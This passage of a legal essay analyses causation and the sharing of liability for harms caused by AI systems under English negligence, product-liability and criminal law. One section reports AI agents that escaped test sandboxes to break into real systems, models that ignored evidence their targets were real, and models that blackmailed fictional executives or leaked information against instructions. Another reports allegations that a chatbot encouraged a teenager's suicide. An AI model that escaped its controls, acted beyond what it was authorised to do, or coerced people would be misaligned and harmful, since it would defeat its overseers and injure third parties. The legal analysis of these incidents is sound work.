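An animal may be a better comparison than a child. A dog decides for itself whether to bite, but no court would excuse a careless owner for that reason, and the dog never becomes legally responsible, however clever it is. Dogs are therefore a counterexample to the draft statement, which, according to Mishcon de Reya, said that English private law had never had to deal with autonomy except in humans.

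Kim (2023) warns in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that calling AI "autonomous" can mislead lawyers, because the harm comes through applications that people build and use. On this view, the court should focus on human decisions, such as what the stock agent could access and who was watching it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think human and machine contributions are too hard to separate for this approach, and would replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault liability. Their proposal may suit some industries, but an English judge deciding a negligence claim cannot adopt it.

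### Whom people regard as the cause

Judges often say that legal causation is a matter of common sense, so it is useful to know how ordinary people judge causation when an AI is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which someone lost money because an AI system hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss.

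In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the user told the AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack. The AI scored 80 on average and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had decided:

| What the user decided | User's average score | AI's average score |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| To make money | 51 | 80 |
| Neither the goal nor the method | 48 | 78 |

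Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. The person scored over 90 and the AI under 30. Participants therefore blamed whoever chose the crime, but they were harsher on a human who chose it than on an AI that did.

The fourth experiment added a developer that had released the system without security tests. Participants considered the developer about as causal as the AI that did the hacking. Including the developer lowered the user's score but hardly affected the AI's. In the fifth, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. This change alone cut the user's score from 51 to 25 when the user had asked only for money.

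These results don't settle the law. A court does not look for the single greatest cause, and the AI's 80 points don't help a claimant, who needs someone to sue. Judges usually decide English negligence claims without a jury, and they have to follow precedent. The findings matter more in the United States, where juries normally decide proximate cause. The fifth experiment should concern lawyers on both sides there, because how responsible a user seems may depend on how a witness describes the software.

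### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The knife and child analogies support opposite conclusions about a company's responsibility when its chatbot's replies contribute to a user's suicide. The user made the final decision, but the company's system produced the words that may have influenced it.

In *Raine v OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 aged 16, are suing in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents. OpenAI has blamed his misuse of the product and says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. Mandagere described the case as ongoing in July 2026.

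*Garcia v Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed. The judge decided only that her allegations, if true, could support those claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

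An English court would start from *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999). A man whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in a cell. The police argued that his deliberate act had broken the chain of causation. The House of Lords rejected this argument because the police had a duty to guard against that very act, but halved the damages to reflect his share of responsibility. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a worker developed severe depression after an accident at work and later took his own life. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the employer had caused the depression that impaired his judgment.

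Under *Reeves*, the main dispute in an English version of *Raine* would be about duty. If the developer had to take reasonable care to protect vulnerable users from suicide, it could not treat a suicide as an intervening act. But a chatbot company has nothing like the control over a user at home that police have over a prisoner in custody. The family's stronger argument is that the product encouraged him, which is worse than failing to stop him. OpenAI's hundred referrals may help it show that it took care, but they also make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because the system had apparently responded to signs of it repeatedly.

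### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests. Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world* describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped a controlled environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real.

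If the owner of one of those systems sued in England, the model's choice would probably not break the chain of causation. The testers had asked the models to practise hacking, and isolation from the internet exists to keep such attacks away from real targets. The case resembles *Dorset Yacht*, with the configuration mistake in place of the officers' sleeping. The type of loss might be a bigger obstacle for the owner, because negligence law compensates purely financial loss only in limited circumstances.

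The disclosures also affect later cases, because courts judge foreseeability by what people could have known at the time. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients paralysed in 1947 by an anaesthetic, after disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Nobody then knew this could happen, so the hospital was not negligent, but a hospital that did the same after the danger became known would have been. A developer whose agent breaks into a real system after the summer of 2026 will find it hard to argue that nobody expected this. The Law Commission had already described tests of 16 leading models, some of which blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information, in some cases against express instructions.

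Defendants can still point out that Anthropic's models were following instructions to hack, which makes their conduct weaker evidence of what a stock-ordering agent might do. A court would also expect less knowledge from the shop than from the agent's developer. Publishing nothing would not necessarily protect a developer, because it also learns of the risk from its competitors' publications, and a claimant may be able to obtain its internal records.

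California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with part of this problem. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." It expressly lets them present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability merely because the AI acted by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. The Legal Statement reaches a similar position without a statute.

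### Criminal law

The leading English criminal case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque was an informed adult who freely chose to inject himself. This reasoning does not apply to defendants who act through children, or through people they have deceived or threatened.

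An AI system is not an informed adult in law, so its output should not break the chain of causation under *Kennedy*. A prosecutor might compare it to an innocent agent, a person who carries out a crime for someone else without knowing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies that idea to people an AI agent hires online for small jobs that together make up a crime. If they do not know about the plan, they are probably innocent. If the user also asked only for something lawful and the AI planned the crime itself, there may be nobody to convict.

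*Kennedy* is a greater obstacle when a chatbot encourages a person to commit a crime. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had praised his plan. A human who said the same things could be guilty as an accessory, even without proof that the encouragement caused the crime. But an accessory must intend to help or encourage, and the chatbot's developer would not normally have that intent.

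Some offences have a looser test of causation. In *Empress Car Company* (1998), a stranger opened a tap on a company's diesel tank and polluted a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution because interference of that sort was an ordinary fact of life. In *Kennedy* the judges confined that approach to pollution offences. It could still apply if an AI system controlling a factory opened the wrong valve and caused pollution, and the court would then have to decide whether such errors had become ordinary.

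Lawyers have examined causation less closely in criminal cases involving AI, partly because many serious offences require intention, knowledge or recklessness. If nobody at the company had the required state of mind, the prosecution fails even if it can prove causation. Courts are more likely to have to decide causation for offences based on carelessness, such as gross negligence manslaughter.

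## Dividing responsibility among suppliers and users, and statutes that ease proof

Several companies have usually handled an AI product by the time it harms someone. If more than one of them was careless, a court must decide which are liable and how they share the cost.

The Law Commission illustrated the problem with a medical diagnosis system. A healthcare provider, such as a hospital, hires an application developer to build it. The application developer starts with a general model from a foundation model developer and fine-tunes it, which means training it further for one job. The hospital compiles the extra training data with help from a specialist data supplier, and another firm writes the surrounding software. Hospital staff then use the finished system on patients. Suppose it misses a tumour:

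| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The choice and labelling of the extra scans | Errors on kinds of patient missing from the data | Checked the labels and the mix of patients |
| Foundation model developer | The general model and its terms of use | Errors of many kinds, in uses it may not know about | Tested the model and published its limits |
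| Application developer | Fine-tuning, final tests and release | A missed tumour | Tested the system on scans like this hospital's |
| Software firm | How scans go in and results come out | A lost scan or a misleading display | Tested the connections and the display |
| Hospital | Whether and how staff use the system | A missed tumour and late treatment | Run a local trial or kept a second reader |

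The hospital almost certainly owes the patient a duty of care, but it may have done nothing wrong if it used the system as intended. The companies further up the supply chain are more likely to have made the mistake, but it is less clear that they owed the patient a duty. The Law Commission noted that the data supplier is far removed from the patient yet may have had significant influence over the system.

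A supplier can be liable even when it is remote from the person harmed. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer could owe a duty to a woman who had bought nothing from it and who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. The reasoning depended partly on the sealed, opaque bottle, because nobody between the factory and the customer could reasonably have examined the drink. A foundation model is different because the application developer is supposed to fine-tune and test it before it is used with patients. That helps the foundation model developer if ordinary tests would have revealed the fault, but much less if the fault came from the original training and nobody downstream could have found it.

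This partly explains the Legal Statement's predictions. According to Whittaker, its drafters expect careless users and the developers of narrow applications to be liable more often than foundation model developers. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports their view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for "unforeseeable downstream harms". Read literally, this gives those developers no special protection, because nobody is liable in negligence for unforeseeable harm. However, a company whose model has thousands of uses knows less about each of them, while a company selling a tumour detector knows what happens if it misses a tumour. A foundation model developer loses much of the advantage of knowing less if it advertises its model to hospitals, or receives reports of missed tumours and ignores them.

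### When the hospital answers for a supplier

The patient would usually prefer to sue the hospital, which is easy to identify and can pay. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. But as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain, this does not extend to an AI tool. Vicarious liability transfers one person's liability to another, and a system without legal personality has no liability to transfer. If a radiologist carelessly accepts the tool's result, however, the hospital is vicariously liable for the radiologist's carelessness.

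The hospital may also owe a non-delegable duty, meaning it can pass the work to someone else but remains responsible if that person does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a duty of this kind. The Legal Statement applies the principle to an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the application developer for a defect, so the patient can sue the trust and leave it to pursue the supplier.

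This spares the patient from choosing the right supplier, but not from proving that somebody was careless. One of Lord Sumption's conditions in *Woodland* is that the contractor was negligent in the function the defendant had delegated to it. The hospital could also cite *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), in which a metal tool splintered and blinded a worker in one eye. His employer was not liable for the manufacturer's negligence because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that rule in 1969, but only for employees.

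A court would therefore have to decide whether the diagnostic system is more like the tool in *Davie* or the swimming contractor in *Woodland*. The system looks like equipment if a radiologist reads every scan and uses it as a check. The patient's argument is much stronger if the hospital lets the system clear scans by itself, because the hospital has then handed over part of the diagnosis.

### Sharing a £1 million loss

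Suppose the patient's losses come to £1 million and she would have avoided them if the hospital had found the tumour in time. The application developer skipped important tests, the hospital never ran a local trial and the data supplier mislabelled some scans. She proves that each failure was a cause of her injury. If no single failure was necessary for the injury, she would need the rule on material contribution to do so. Each of the three is then liable to her for the full £1 million, although she cannot recover more than that in total.

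A defendant that pays can recover part of the money from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The judge sets shares that are "just and equitable", considering how much each party's conduct contributed to the damage and how blameworthy it was. For example, a judge might assign 50% to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the data supplier. If the hospital has paid the patient £1 million, it can claim £500,000 from the developer and £200,000 from the data supplier, and it bears the remaining £300,000.

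Now suppose the developer is insolvent and uninsured. The patient still receives £1 million, but the hospital cannot recover the developer's £500,000. If the data supplier pays only its original £200,000, the hospital bears £800,000. The hospital would argue that the two solvent parties should share the whole loss in proportion to their responsibility, 30 to 20, so that the hospital bears £600,000 and the data supplier £400,000. The Act does not prescribe either result, but the second seems fairer, because the hospital did nothing to justify making it bear the entire risk of the developer's insolvency.

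The patient's own carelessness would reduce her damages under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. If she had ignored letters asking her to return for another scan, the judge might hold her 20% responsible and award £800,000. Following *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1988), the judge would first compare her conduct with that of all the defendants together, then divide liability for the £800,000 among the defendants.

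In AI cases this defence will more often concern people who relied on an output without checking it. The Legal Statement has no new rule for them. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, its main themes are whether the user was commercial and how far the user verified the output. An accountancy firm that copies an AI system's tax calculation into a client's return should expect a larger reduction than a member of the public who trusts the same calculation.

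A hospital liable only because of a non-delegable duty may have done nothing wrong itself. Mills & Reeve note that it can seek a contribution from the developer at fault, and the 1978 Act allows the judge to order a complete indemnity.

The hospital and the developer can change all of these figures by contract. They cannot sign away the patient's claim, but they can agree which of them will finally bear the cost, or cap what one can recover from the other. A&O Shearman describe application developers and deployers as a "squeezed middle" between their suppliers and their customers. A small developer may have to accept a foundation model supplier's standard terms, which limit what it can recover, and then promise the hospital much more than that.

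In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and rules that place responsibility on whoever can best prevent harm. That principle does not always favour the deployer, since only the hospital could easily have tried the system on its own scanners. The government had two months to reply, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments.

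### A jury divides fault between a driver and Tesla

*Benavides v Tesla* (2025) shows how much it matters whether each defendant is liable for the whole loss. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

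On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and set compensation at $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla's was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

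If an English court had found Tesla and McGee liable for the same harm, the claimants could have recovered all their compensation from Tesla. Tesla would then have had to pursue McGee for his 67% share, $86 million, which few drivers could pay. But English courts rarely award punitive damages, so Tesla would probably have paid less in total.

The verdict also bears on intervening acts. Tesla blamed McGee alone, and he had clearly been careless, but the jury still found that the car's design and Tesla's warnings were a legal cause of the crash. If the danger of a driver-assistance system is that drivers stop paying attention, it is hard to treat a driver's inattention as an intervening act.

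### Can a log show who was at fault?

Percentages like these need some basis, and *Acting with AI* argues that broad foreseeability cannot provide it. If it is enough to foresee that AI agents sometimes go wrong, both the developer and the user could foresee the accident, and a court has no reason to choose 67 and 33 over 33 and 67.

The paper proposes that the court examine the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals, to find the step at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would show that he had authorised the goal but not the payment. The developer or deployer might then be liable for letting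 the agent make large commitments without confirmation, unless the user had knowingly given it general authority to spend. If the log was missing or incomplete, the court could draw an inference against the company responsible for keeping it.

This works well for a dispute between a user and the company behind an agent. It is much less useful to the patient with the missed tumour, who never gave the system an instruction. The log might show that a radiologist accepted the result in four seconds, but it would not show whether the data supplier or the foundation model developer had been careless months earlier. The paper also acknowledges that the company most likely to be liable often controls the log.

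English judges have less need for a new theory, because the 1978 Act already requires them to consider responsibility for the damage, which is wider than foreseeability. A log would be valuable evidence of that responsibility, but the judge would still have to decide how serious a skipped test is compared with a radiologist's haste.

### What each statute leaves to prove

Some statutes remove the need to prove fault, and others also ease the proof of defect or causation:

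| Law | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, and that the breach caused the harm |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | A defect in a product, and that the defect caused the harm |
| Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | That an insured self-driving vehicle, while driving itself, caused the accident and the resulting harm |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Harm, defect and causation, with presumptions that can supply the last two |

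Under the 1987 Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The claimant need not always explain what went wrong inside it. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a mountain bike's handlebar broke and the rider fell. The rider won because the judge found that a defect had probably caused the break, although nobody had established how the defect arose. The family of the infant injured by the cleaning robot could make the same argument, since a cleaning robot should not injure infants, whatever the reason.

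The missed tumour is a harder case. If a system finds 97% of tumours and people are entitled to expect only that rate, one miss does not make it defective. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reports legal scholar Mindy Duffourc's argument that the usual test is hard to apply to AI products because they exhibit "behavior", whereas older products had a fixed condition. An engineer can compare a cracked handlebar with a sound one, but it is much less obvious what to compare with a single wrong diagnosis.

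The 1987 Act also lets a producer escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI company could use this defence to revive some of the arguments about unpredictability that strict liability was supposed to avoid. It also remains doubtful whether the Act covers software supplied on its own.

The 2018 Act goes furthest in helping victims. If an officially recognised self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who need not prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The vehicle must still have caused the accident, and the Act does not define "caused". If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who jumped in front of it too late for any driver to stop, the insurer may argue that the pedestrian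 alone caused the accident. The Act would not have covered a car like McGee's, because Autopilot required him to keep watching the road.

The European Union uses presumptions to ease proof. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put the Directive into national law by the same date. It does not bind English courts, but British companies selling in the EU will have to deal with it.

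Under the Directive, a court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If the product's technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must also presume whichever of them the claimant cannot prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

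The wider rule suits an opaque AI system, but it does not guarantee that a claimant will succeed. The patient whose wrong dose had a 40% chance of coming from an untested update might still lose, because a 40% chance is difficult to call "likely".

These presumptions apply to claims for defective products. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sued for negligence. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed a causal link between the two. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. EU law therefore now makes it easier to prove a claim against the maker of a diagnostic system, but not a claim that a hospital used the system carelessly.

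### The Law Commission's proposals of October 2026

The Law Commission's *Product liability* outlines a consultation that opened on 8 October 2026. The Commission accepts that people who sue under the 1987 Act can struggle to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, especially when the technology is complicated.

The Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, whether built into a machine or downloaded. The Act would then cover a claim over the missed tumour even if the diagnostic system was purely software. This change alone would not make causation easier to prove.

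It would also clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. If the producer modifies it, the long-stop, which normally ends claims ten years after supply, would restart. That matters for AI products because updates can change them so much. But a claimant would still need to show that the modified product was defective and caused the harm.

The Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. As described in the outline, this is narrower than the EU's approach, under which courts can also presume causation. The difference would hardly matter to the infant's family, because everyone knows that the robot caused the injury, but it could matter a great deal to the patient with the tumour. Even if the court presumed that the system was defective, she might still have to prove that a sound system would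 have found this tumour and that earlier treatment would have helped.

The Commission's other proposal for such cases is a "risk-sharing mechanism". The outline gives no formula, but the name suggests a claimant might recover part of the loss when the evidence is not enough to determine who should bear it. If the mechanism worked like *Barker v Corus*, the patient with a 40% case would receive 40% of the damages. That would ease the all-or-nothing effect of the "but for" test more directly than a presumption of defect would.

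Many negligence claims would stay outside the scheme. The patient would still need negligence to sue a hospital whose staff had misused a system that had no defect. A business with no contract to rely on would also need negligence to seek compensation for purely financial loss after an AI agent made a bad trade. The proposals would extend the Act to property with mixed private and professional uses and to destroyed or corrupted data, but they would not create a general right to compensation for any harm an AI system causes.

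Freshfields, which advises large companies, warned when the review began that reform in favour of claimants could burden businesses and deter investment. The warning has some merit. A presumption will sometimes make a company pay for a product that was not defective, simply because the company could not prove otherwise. But companies that sell in the EU will face such presumptions anyway, and a developer is usually better placed than a patient to keep the evidence that would rebut one. Industry groups and insurers had also expressed concern that the regime needed reform, according to the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025).

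The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government has promised a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that this second consultation will build on the Commission's review. Parliament would still have to pass any change to the 1987 Act, so reform is unlikely before 2028.
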